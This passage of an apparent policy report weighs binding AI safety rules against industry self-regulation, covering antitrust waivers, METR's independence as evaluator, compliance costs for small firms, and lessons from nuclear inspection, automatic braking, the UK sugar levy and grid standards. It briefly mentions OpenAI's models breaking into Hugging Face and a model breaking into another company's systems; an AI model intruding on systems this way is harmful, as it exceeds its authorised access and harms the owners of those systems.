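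Other antitrust experts told reporters that existing doctrine already lets companies cooperate to prevent a catastrophe. They cited a statement by the US antitrust authorities that allows firms to share information on cybersecurity. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for a waiver "a ruse".

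These positions mostly concern different conduct, so they conflict less than they appear to. Companies can probably already warn each other about an attack or a failed test. An agreement on how fast each will improve its models is legally far riskier. Amodei's second step includes both, but "safety conversations" describes only the harmless part. AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators by October for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

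The law has good reason to distrust such an agreement. Suppose two leading companies each spend $20 billion a year on research, mostly to keep up with each other. If both halve their spending, neither loses its position and each saves $10 billion, while customers wait longer for better models. The companies would profit from the deal whether or not it made anyone safer.

Felstead, who argued in an earlier paper that antitrust worries deter useful safety work between laboratories, still opposes a general exemption. He thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop when their models cross set thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. He doubts that Congress will pass one soon, but if it did, most of the case for a waiver would disappear, and so would the combination that alarmed Ferguson. A company that kept asking for permission to agree on the pace after a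 law had set it would deserve much more suspicion.

### METR's independence

Amodei named METR as the kind of evaluator he had in mind, and Sacks replied that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR's independence matters to Anthropic's competitors as well as the public. If a government required every frontier company to give METR access to its systems, Anthropic's rivals would have to admit an organisation they might consider close to Anthropic.

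Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard reasonably well. Its website says that it is funded by donations and discloses conflicts of interest that it cannot remove, though AI companies have given it free access to their models. Its donation page bars gifts from employees of frontier AI companies or made at their direction. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had described a looser rule in an undated post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, which allowed gifts from laboratory employees below the senior decision-makers as long as they made up less than half of METR's funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

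Critics also point to METR's donors. A widely read post by Kevin Bass claimed that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund METR through charitable foundations. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without checking it. Moskovitz did put his Anthropic shares into a foundation. The latest tax filing of Good Ventures, one of the charities Bass named, doesn't list Anthropic, but it groups private holdings together, so it neither supports nor refutes his claim. Even if Bass is right, a donor's indirect interest is a weaker conflict than payment from a client.

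The personal connections are better documented. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would force METR to withdraw from auditing Anthropic.

METR's conduct since then counts in its favour. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that in October six METR employees received office space, hardware and internal access at Anthropic, and that they may publish without the company's approval. Three weeks later METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as the year before, despite Amodei's calls to slow down. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) gave this finding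 wide publicity shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, a time when an evaluator trying to please the company would not have released it.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers move faster. Gyges' strongest objection is to this kind of power, since Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors hold their position by law, while METR can embarrass Anthropic only as long as Anthropic gives it access.

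Accenture's role raises the problem Gomez found in the rating agencies, because the company being evaluated pays the evaluator. Accenture has revenue of roughly $70 billion a year, so $200 million does not make the firm dependent on Anthropic, but the managers who run the contract could still be reluctant to lose it.

### What compliance has cost small firms

AI safety laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on small developers. The closest comparison is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which economists have studied in some detail. Since May 2018 it has applied to almost every business that handles Europeans' personal data.

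*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside vendors that provide them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement of the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, began, websites cut their use of vendors for European visitors by 15%. They were more likely to drop small vendors, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained relative share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

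Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019 and estimated that GDPR drove out about a third of existing apps and halved the arrival of new ones. Some of the apps that left may have depended on data collection the law was meant to stop, so their exit may not have been a loss to the public, but the fall in new apps is harder to justify on those grounds.

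These studies support the critics' basic claim that a uniform rule can favour large firms, but they are less informative about frontier AI. A legal bill can close a one-person app business that has almost no other costs, whereas a $20 million audit would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run. The price of computing power already keeps most newcomers from developing frontier models.

Exempting smaller developers may not solve the problem. Websites dropped small vendors partly because a well-known name looked safer. A hospital or a bank may prefer an AI model that has passed an official audit for the same reason, even if the law doesn't require smaller developers to have one. Those developers would then have to buy the audit anyway to keep their customers.

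### Rules that apply only to the largest developers

Amodei's main reply to the charge is that Anthropic asks for rules that spare small companies. In an August post on X, he wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and help their challengers. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts developers below a cut-off of $500 million. He also argued that compulsory tests should be stricter for frontier models than for weaker ones.

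Such a cut-off helps a lot in the earlier example. The firm with $200 million in revenue pays nothing, and the hardest-hit firm is one that has just reached $500 million. It pays 4% of its revenue for the $20 million audit, still over 100 times the large firm's share. If the evaluators cost $200 million a year, as Accenture reportedly does, that firm would pay 40%. An exemption therefore protects start-ups well but can leave a barrier for the medium-sized firms most likely to challenge the leaders. Lawmakers could lower this barrier by basing the size of the audit on the number and danger of a developer's models.

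Critics reply that a fixed revenue threshold covers more firms as an industry grows, even if nobody amends the law. Anthropic's revenue increased more than sevenfold in the first eight months of 2026. A start-up earning $75 million that grew at the same rate would pass $500 million within the year. Legislators can also set a lower threshold in the next bill. SB 1047, California's failed 2024 bill, had a lower threshold, and Amodei says that Anthropic objected to it.

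Thresholds also affect companies' behaviour. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found unusually many French companies with just under 50 employees, the size at which many labour rules begin to apply. An AI developer is unlikely to turn away hundreds of millions of dollars in sales to avoid an audit, but it might keep its training budget just under a limit.

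A threshold based on what models can do would track the danger more closely than one based on money. It would also treat challengers differently depending on how close they are to the leaders. Suppose a speed limit allows models at the frontier to improve by 5 points a year, while a challenger 20 points behind may improve by 10. The challenger catches up in four years, but then the limit applies to it too and it can no longer overtake. Such a rule would help followers catch up but stop them from passing the leaders, so both Amodei and his critics could claim to be right.

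Open-weight models are the hardest case. Their developers cannot control downloaded copies, so they could not obey a rule requiring them to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model. Such a rule would remove some of the strongest competition to Anthropic and OpenAI, though it would also address a real danger. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open weights, but he supports testing such models as they approach the frontier. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the industry's biggest players, except Anthropic, signed a letter in favour of open-weight models that Jensen Huang organised in July.

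### Which companies backed which bills

If binding rules mainly protected the biggest companies, those companies should have been asking for them all along. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, as did Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which invest in start-ups. Anthropic asked for changes and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI urged Newsom to treat companies that follow federal or European rules as complying with California's.

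By September 2026 OpenAI had come to support mandatory requirements and Hassabis had endorsed a version of the slowdown. Meta had done neither, although it is far richer than Anthropic or OpenAI. Support for binding rules seems to follow the strength of a company's models more closely than its wealth. This could be because the leading firms want to protect their lead, or because they are the first to see what the strongest models can do. OpenAI changed its position after its own models broke into Hugging Face, which lends some support to the second explanation. The leaders' earlier opposition is harder to explain as protecting a lead, since OpenAI already had one of the strongest models in 2024.

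### Telling a self-serving rule from a protective one

Kahn, replying to Sacks, conceded that big restaurant chains can follow food safety rules more easily than family businesses can, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. Almost any safety rule will give large firms some advantage. The features below help show whether a rule helps its backers more than the danger requires.

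| Feature | More likely self-serving | More likely protective |
|---|---|---|
| Main cost to the firms that back it | Fees and paperwork they can easily afford | Delays or limits on their own best models |
| Choice of evaluators | A short list with no published way to join it | Anyone who meets published criteria |
| Reach | Every developer, or all above a fixed sum of money | Developers of models that pass a stated level of danger |
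| Effect on other laws | Replaces legal liability and stronger state laws | Leaves them in place |

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how far AI may speed up its own development, and pacing of the frontier. The last two would restrict Anthropic most, and a company that only wanted to burden small rivals would have left them out. The auditing elements are more open to abuse, because they would become a barrier like the one Gomez described if regulators approved a few evaluators and gave no one else a way to qualify.

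Anthropic's record is weakest on the fourth row of the table. A draft bill that it shared with Congress leaked in the autumn. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no law at all because it would have displaced so much state law. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin also read it as making it extremely difficult for the federal government to block a model. Displacing state law and making models hard to block would loosen the constraints on Anthropic without hurting start-ups, so these provisions fit Carpenter's corrosive capture better than the charge Sacks and Gomez made. Amodei has since come out against broad preemption, as Mowshowitz noted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

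Sacks and Erickson both preferred product liability to audits, and Erickson gave the better reason. An audit costs every firm a similar amount, while liability grows with the harm a product does, so it falls most heavily on the companies with the most users. But a start-up with $200 million in revenue could not pay for a disaster that cost billions. Its owners would lose only the company, so they would have too little reason to be careful. A law that required audits and kept liability would address both weaknesses, and a company's reaction to that combination would be good evidence of what it wanted.

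## Industries where self-regulation has worked, and why

American nuclear operators have inspected one another's plants since the early 1980s, and their safety record has improved greatly. Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to fit automatic brakes as standard and did so years before any law required it. Self-regulation has worked less well in the chemical industry, where members of the Responsible Care programme cut their pollution no faster than similar firms outside it.

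### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated wanted stricter federal regulation but also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the national commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes INPO in detail because that commission was considering whether the oil industry should copy it.

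At the time, INPO had about 400 staff and a budget of $99 million a year, which the utilities paid in proportion to the number of reactors they owned. It inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for a single inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more reviewing its findings. It watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined how the plant investigated its own mistakes. INPO avoided checklists, which encourage box-ticking.

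Each site then received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10–15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 triggers a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 operating companies in a private room and showed them every grade, which the public never saw. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain why on the spot. The others might offer to lend staff to a struggling plant.

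A bad grade also costs money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by its policyholders, provides essentially all the property insurance for American nuclear plants, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024). NEIL can see INPO's grades and charges lower premiums for the best plants. A utility that left INPO would have to prove to NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, which none had tried to do by 2011, and would probably lose its cover.

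INPO did not have this authority at first. Some members challenged it during its first five years, according to a presentation published by the think tank CSIS. The turning point came at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Starting in December 1984, INPO inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and sharper letters, but the plant did not improve enough. In March 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), ordered it to shut down. When the owner submitted a recovery plan, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

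Peer pressure had failed at Peach Bottom for more than two years before the regulator stepped in, but INPO's complaints prompted the shutdown. The two bodies still work this way. INPO keeps its grades from the public, but it meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. A chief executive who ignores INPO therefore knows that the NRC may step in and close the plant.

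### Why one accident threatened every operator

After Three Mile Island, Walter McCarthy, the chief executive of Detroit Edison, told the heads of other nuclear utilities that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's book on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), takes its title from the remark.

Nuclear operators depended on one another's safety because their customers could do without nuclear power. Taylor and Wolak (2012) point out in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* that other kinds of power station make the same electricity, so a government can respond to one accident by closing every reactor or refusing to license new ones. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, several European countries decided to abandon nuclear power, although their own plants had not failed. Banks face less of this danger because people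 think the economy cannot run without them, which may be why they did so little to restrain one another before 2008.

American law increased nuclear operators' stake in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor licensee must help pay if an accident at someone else's plant costs more than that plant's own liability insurance covers. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a report by Congress's auditors, put the limit on these payments at $95.8 million per reactor in 2004. With about 100 reactors, the payments could total nearly $10 billion.

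Operators also had less to gain from taking risks. Government agencies regulated their revenue, which limited how much a utility could profit from neglecting maintenance. Careful operation also made money, since a plant that rarely breaks down sells more electricity. The average American plant raised its output from roughly 50% of its maximum in the early 1970s to roughly 91% in 2010. At a hypothetical price of $40 a megawatt-hour, the same improvement would earn a 1,000-megawatt reactor about $144 million more a year.

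Taylor and Wolak warn that this condition is weakening. Changes in the electricity industry have created conflicts between safety and profit like those in finance, and they think nuclear safety regulation may have to change in response.

### The evidence on nuclear safety

The United States has had no major nuclear plant accident since Three Mile Island. Automatic emergency shutdowns have become much rarer, and the industry has cut its rate of collective radiation accidents to a sixth of its 1980s level, according to the oil spill commission.

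INPO's contribution to this is uncertain. Every operator joined, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for chemicals. The NRC also had strong reasons to regulate more strictly after 1979, and utilities had a financial reason to run their plants better. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has faulted both INPO and the NRC for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough. It also questions whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it, which outsiders cannot check because the grades are secret.

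Electric utilities' handling of coal ash, which is toxic, helps to show what the regulator contributed to nuclear safety. When political opposition blocked regulation of the ash, utilities relied on a voluntary "Action Plan" from an industry group, and the US Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also ran nuclear plants that INPO inspected. One case proves little, but it suggests that the good nuclear record is not explained by electricity companies being unusually responsible.

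### Twenty carmakers and automatic brakes

Automatic emergency braking detects an imminent crash with sensors such as radar and cameras, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. In March 2016 carmakers with more than 99% of the American market promised to make it standard on nearly all new cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body backed by insurers, brokered the promise.

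The promise was far more precise than the White House accord on AI. Each company had to fit the system to at least 95% of its cars and trucks weighing up to 8,500 pounds by the production year that ended in August 2023. It also had to attest that the system met a stated performance level.

By 2020 ten of the twenty automakers had met the target early, but five still fitted automatic emergency braking to less than half of their vehicles, as IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) reported. The slower firms then caught up quickly. Stellantis, which makes Jeep and Chrysler cars, went from 43% in 2021 to 96% in 2022, and General Motors went from 73% to 98% a year later. All twenty met the target on time, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

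Annual reports listed each automaker's percentage by name, so any buyer or journalist could see who was behind. In November 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to make automatic emergency brakes compulsory, so companies that lagged would soon have to fit them anyway. Stellantis, General Motors and several others caught up mostly after that law passed, so nobody can say how much of the late increase the voluntary promise caused.

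NHTSA's *U.S. DOT and IIHS announce historic commitment of 20 automakers* (2016) predicted that the voluntary commitment would make automatic emergency braking standard three years sooner than a rule could. IIHS estimated that this would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries. Its 2023 forecast was higher, at 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries prevented by 2025, based on research showing that such systems cut rear-end crashes by half. The time saved also looks larger in hindsight, because the federal rule did not come until 2024 and gave most carmakers until 2029. But some companies would have fitted the brakes without the commitment, which makes the real gain smaller. The commitment may also have made a rule seem less urgent, in which case it caused part of the delay it appears to have avoided.

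### The promise compared with the federal rule

| | Promise of 2016 | Federal rule of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 95% of each company's light vehicles, with heavier ones added by 2025 | All new vehicles up to 10,000 pounds |
| Deadline for large carmakers | August 2023 | September 2029 (NHTSA has proposed 2031) |
| Test with a vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid a collision at up to 62 mph |
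| Pedestrians | Not covered | Must detect and avoid them, by day and in the dark |

A car that braked from 25 to 15 mph before hitting the one in front would meet the automakers' voluntary promise on automatic emergency braking. That helps, because the car would lose nearly two-thirds of its energy before the impact. But a car at 62 mph carries about six times as much energy as one at 25. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) explains that the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen at speeds above those the promise covered, and estimates that the new rule would save at least 362 lives a year.

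NHTSA also doubted that market pressure would do as much for pedestrians, because the brakes would then be protecting people outside the vehicle. The market has done better than that argument suggests, since Consumer Reports found by 2023 that the standard systems typically detected pedestrians, though they may not do so as well in the dark.

The trade association for most of the large carmakers sued over the automatic emergency braking rule in January 2025, arguing that it was practically impossible to meet with the available technology, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. NHTSA had based the rule partly on tests in which many 2019 and 2020 models repeatedly avoided crashes at higher speeds. But in November 2026 NHTSA conceded in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*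 that the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models struggled at high speed and in low light. Road safety campaigners called the two-year extension unnecessary in a statement quoted in Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026).

Both sides of the argument about voluntary standards can cite this history. The carmakers' promise quickly spread a modest safeguard that worked, while the government's more ambitious rule is late and may have required too much too soon. Yet carmakers that had kept the promise went to court when the government required brakes that work at the speeds at which most deaths occur.

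### Conditions for success

The nuclear and car industries shared several conditions that help to explain their success, although neither had all of them in full.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Carmakers | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | 26 utilities | 20 companies | A handful lead, but others follow within months |
| Visible performance | To inspectors, insurers and other chief executives | To everyone, every year | Mostly what companies choose to publish |
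| Harm that falls on members | Yes, an accident can ruin the plant and threaten the industry | Partly, since buyers want protection for themselves | Disputed |
| Limited price competition | Yes, while governments regulated revenue | No | No |
| Outside body able to punish | The NRC can close a plant | NHTSA can set a binding rule | Weak in US federal law |

The car industry shows that firms can compete hard on price and still keep a safety promise if the safeguard is cheap and everyone adopts it by the same date. NHTSA estimated that its much stricter rule would cost $354 million a year, or about $24 a vehicle if carmakers sell 15 million. No carmaker would lose many sales over that. Price competition is a bigger obstacle to keeping such promises when the safeguard is expensive.

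Frontier AI companies come closest to meeting the first condition because there are so few of them that their leaders can meet in one room, as the White House signing showed. But as with DNA screening, the few companies that don't take part could still enable deliberate misuse.

Safety performance is harder to measure in AI. A test driver can measure whether a car stops, and INPO can count emergency shutdowns and radiation doses. AI has no agreed equivalent, and Anthropic gave up its old thresholds partly because its tests of dangerous capabilities were too ambiguous. AI companies would also be reluctant to let competitors inspect them. INPO sends employees of one utility into another's control room, but American reactors use a small number of known designs. The oil spill commission doubted that drilling companies would accept such inspections, because they might expose confidential technology.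 AI companies have at least as much confidential technology to protect. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence in November, and it is unlikely to let OpenAI's engineers inspect a training run.

Independent evaluators such as METR can overcome the problem of secrecy as long as companies keep giving them access. Nuclear operators did not always cooperate either. Officials recalled that each utility behaved like an "island unto itself" before the Three Mile Island accident.

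Opinions differ most on whether an AI accident would hurt the AI industry as a whole. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) raises the possibility of "an AI Three Mile Island", a disaster that would damage every developer's reputation. If companies expect one, they have the same reason to police their rivals that nuclear operators had. But a meltdown also destroys an expensive plant, whereas a model that breaks into another company's systems still works afterward. Governments may also treat AI more like banking than nuclear power if they think their economies depend on it. In response to the Hugging Face break-in, the White House asked the industry for a voluntary accord and shut nobody down, which supports that view so far. An accident that killed people might bring a harsher response.

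Limits on profit in the nuclear industry meant that a utility could make only a little more money by cutting corners. AI laboratories face no such limits, and one that cuts corners may win a market worth trillions of dollars. The carmakers' example suggests that the voluntary AI measures most likely to last are those that are cheap and easy to check, such as reporting incidents or publishing the results of outside tests. Delaying a valuable model is expensive and hard for outsiders to verify.

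American AI companies also lack a regulator like the NRC. The export control order against Anthropic was not a penalty under a published safety standard. But some state laws and the European Union's AI Act now provide for fines, so companies face a greater threat of penalties than when they signed the first pledges.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The AI industry's closest equivalent to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and in 2025 the members agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. This resembles one part of INPO's work, the private website where it posts lessons from inspections without naming the plant. The Forum is not known to inspect its members, grade them or confront a chief executive with a bad result. xAI, which has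 one of the weakest safety records among the leading developers, was not among those six members. Nuclear operators had reason to join INPO because of their insurer and their regulator, and peer pressure cannot influence a company that has no reason to join.

AI companies could afford to do more. The $99 million budget of INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulator, would be about 0.15% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its August 2026 pace. The oil spill commission thought a self-policing body also had to be separate from the industry's lobbyists, so it rejected the American Petroleum Institute for the role.

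Antitrust law limits what such a body could do, whether or not Amodei gets the waiver he requested. Oil executives would also have wanted assurances that joint safety work would not lead to antitrust claims. An AI body that showed chief executives one another's safety grades would probably be defensible. It would be much harder to defend if members agreed to hold back a lagging firm's model, or if Google, Amazon and Microsoft together refused to rent that firm computing power. INPO largely avoids this problem because competitors apply the pressure but others impose the penalties. The NRC closes the plant, the insurer raises the premium and the company's own board dismisses the executives.

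### Making developers insure one another

Insurance could give AI companies a similar arrangement. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (which did not fund the research), proposes that the law require the few largest developers to carry catastrophe insurance. Ideally, they would buy it from a specialised mutual that they owned together.

Mutual insurance has to overcome moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. Suppose a developer can save $100 million a year by skipping a safeguard, but doing so adds two percentage points to the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster. The expected harm is $200 million a year. A developer with only $1 billion to lose bears just $20 million of that, so it profits by skipping the safeguard. Now suppose the developer belongs to a mutual insurer with four others, and all five pay equal premiums. The expected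 harm adds $40 million to its premium, still less than it saves. But the other members together pay the remaining $160 million, so they have a strong reason to send inspectors. If the mutual finds that the safeguard is missing and charges the developer the full $200 million, skipping it is no longer profitable.

The benefit therefore comes from inspections and premiums that reflect risk, and a mutual that charged every member the same would achieve little. Trout would also bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, because the developer would then pay its own claims and nobody else would have a reason to monitor it.

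Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers. Responsible Care did least to prevent such harm, so compulsory insurance might work where informal cooperation has failed.

Insurers have often been poor regulators. Trout cites critics who found that some insurers charged too little for risks to win customers, failed to coordinate with one another, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information. A single specialised insurer would have no competitors to undercut, but it would struggle to price AI disasters that have never happened. The largest disasters might also cost far more than any group of companies could pay.

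Trout does not expect such an insurer to appear without a government mandate, so the proposal would use a binding requirement to create the mutual interest that nuclear operators had. Even then, an AI mutual would have to invent its own way to judge whether a developer is safe, whereas NEIL, the nuclear insurer, could rely on INPO's inspectors and grades.

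## What changed when voluntary rules became compulsory

Compulsory insurance for AI developers would be new, but governments have replaced voluntary rules with binding ones in other industries. Britain put a levy on sugary drinks while it relied on a voluntary programme to cut sugar in most other sweet foods. The US Congress made power grid standards enforceable after a blackout, and placed high-risk chemical plants under federal security rules that lapsed in 2023.

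### Sugar in British foods and drinks

In 2016 the British government launched a programme to cut the sugar in ten kinds of food that children eat a lot of, including biscuits, breakfast cereals and chocolate. The target was a 20% cut by 2020, with 5% due by 2018, and companies faced no penalty for missing it. Officials measured the average sugar per 100 grams, weighted by sales so that popular products counted for more.

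Average sugar content fell by only 3.5% between 2015 and 2020, according to the UK government's *Sugar reduction* (2022). It fell by 14.9% in breakfast cereals and 13.5% in yogurts, but by 0.9% in chocolate. In food from restaurants, cafés and takeaways it fell by 0.2% from 2017, though these figures are weaker because they don't account for how much of each product people bought. The total weight of sugar sold in these foods for eating at home rose by 7.1%, partly because people ate at home more during the pandemic.

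Independent researchers found a little more progress. In *The sugar content of foods in the UK by category and company*, Bandy, Scarborough and colleagues (2021) used different sales data for five of the categories and estimated a fall of 5.2% by 2018, compared with the government's figure of 2.9%, although one of their tests could not rule out chance. Of the 50 leading companies they examined, 24 had met the interim target.

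For soft drinks, the government instead announced a levy on manufacturers and importers in March 2016, which took effect in April 2018. They paid 24p a litre on drinks with at least 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18p on drinks with at least 5 but less than 8 grams, and nothing on drinks with less. At those rates, a company selling 50 million litres a year of a drink with 10 grams would owe £12 million a year. It would still owe that much if it cut the sugar to 8 grams, but would owe nothing if it cut it to 4.9 grams.

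Average sugar in the drinks covered by the levy fell by 46% between 2015 and 2020, and the UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025) put the fall at 47% by 2024. So many drinks had dropped below 5 grams that the levy raised £240 million in its first year instead of the £520 million the government had forecast. Action on Sugar's *New statistics reveal significant sugar reduction as a result of the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* reported that the volume of drinks sold rose by 13.5% up to 2024, while the total sugar in them fell by 39.8%.

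Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, tested whether the levy caused the change. They recorded the drinks on sale on supermarket websites at 85 points between September 2015 and February 2019, and projected the pre-announcement trend forward. By the end, the share of drinks above the 5-gram line was 33.8 percentage points lower than the projection. Exempt fruit juices and milk drinks showed little sign of a similar change, which makes a general shift in taste a less likely explanation.

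The levy therefore reached companies that had not volunteered to cut sugar. Before it was announced, only the supermarkets Tesco and Asda had publicly said they would gradually cut the sugar in their fizzy drinks, according to *Labelling changes in response to a tax on sugar-sweetened beverages*. Other companies could still refuse to cut sugar, but they had to pay the levy. Brogaard and Vyas (2026) found in *Assessing recent changes to the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* that drinks with more than 8 grams of sugar per 100 ml fell from 28% to 12% of the litres households bought. They report that about 80% of the fall in calories came from new recipes and the rest from shoppers switching to other drinks.

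### Why biscuits are a poor comparison for cola

The gap between 3.5% and 46% overstates the effect of compulsion. Sweeteners and water can replace most of the sugar in a drink, but sugar makes up about half the weight of the average chocolate bar, and a manufacturer that removes it has to put something in its place. Soft drink companies also say that they were already cutting sugar before the levy.

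Sweetened milk drinks are a closer match than biscuits. The levy exempted them, and in 2018 they joined the voluntary programme with a target of cutting sugar by 20% by 2021. Their average sugar fell by 29.7% between 2017 and 2020, beating the target early. Sugar in yogurt drinks, which had the same target, had fallen by only 15.2% by 2024. The levy's advantage is more than 40 percentage points when compared with biscuits but about 16 when compared with milk drinks, which also had fewer years to change.

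But the milk drink makers did face a threat of regulation. In 2018 the government suggested that it might extend the levy to them, as Jones, Forde and colleagues (2023) noted in *Industry views of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy*. The makers' progress may be a case of the forestalling that Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled. If so, it delayed the levy on their drinks for about ten years. In November 2025 the government decided to end the exemption in January 2028.

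### Reliability rules for the power grid

On 14 August 2003 the largest blackout in North American history cut power to up to 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, according to *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004). NS Energy's *USA . BLACKOUTS* put the damage at $4 billion to $10 billion.

The grid already had voluntary reliability rules, written by the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry-sponsored body. The Washington Times (2004) reported that investigators had linked at least seven violations of these rules to the blackout. FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility whose lines failed first, lacked the long-term planning and backup systems that the industry recommended, so it had a poor understanding of its own network. An hour before the blackout, shutting off 200 megawatts might have kept the trouble from spreading.

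FirstEnergy saved the cost of that planning, while most of the people who lost power were other companies' customers. NERC could not fine a utility for ignoring its rules. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004) concluded that the blackout was preventable and recommended "first and foremost" that governments make the rules mandatory, with substantial penalties.

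Congress made the grid's reliability standards compulsory in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, so a utility that runs part of the high-voltage grid can no longer choose whether to comply. The industry's body still writes the standards, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them, and since June 2007 violations have carried fines of up to $1 million a day. This is close to the arrangement that Thomas borrowed from finance as a model for AI.

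The 2005 law's effect on reliability is much harder to establish. Very large blackouts are rare. If one came every 25 years on average, there would be a 45% chance of a 20-year stretch without one even if the law had changed nothing. Everyday power cuts are a poor measure because most start on local distribution lines, which the law does not cover. Violation counts from before and after the law are hard to compare because utilities had little reason to report breaches when the rules were voluntary.

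The best evidence that compulsory standards have limits comes from Texas, where a winter storm in February 2021 froze power plants and gas equipment, and millions of people lost electricity. Mandatory standards applied to the Texas grid, but they did not yet require plants to prepare for extreme cold. The industry had responded to similar blackouts in 2011 with voluntary guidance, which did not prevent the 2021 failures. Regulators approved compulsory cold-weather standards a few months after the 2021 storm.

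### Security at American chemical plants

After the September 2001 attacks, American officials worried that terrorists might target plants holding toxic or explosive chemicals. The American Chemistry Council, the trade association whose Responsible Care programme had done little about pollution, required its members to assess their weaknesses and improve security.

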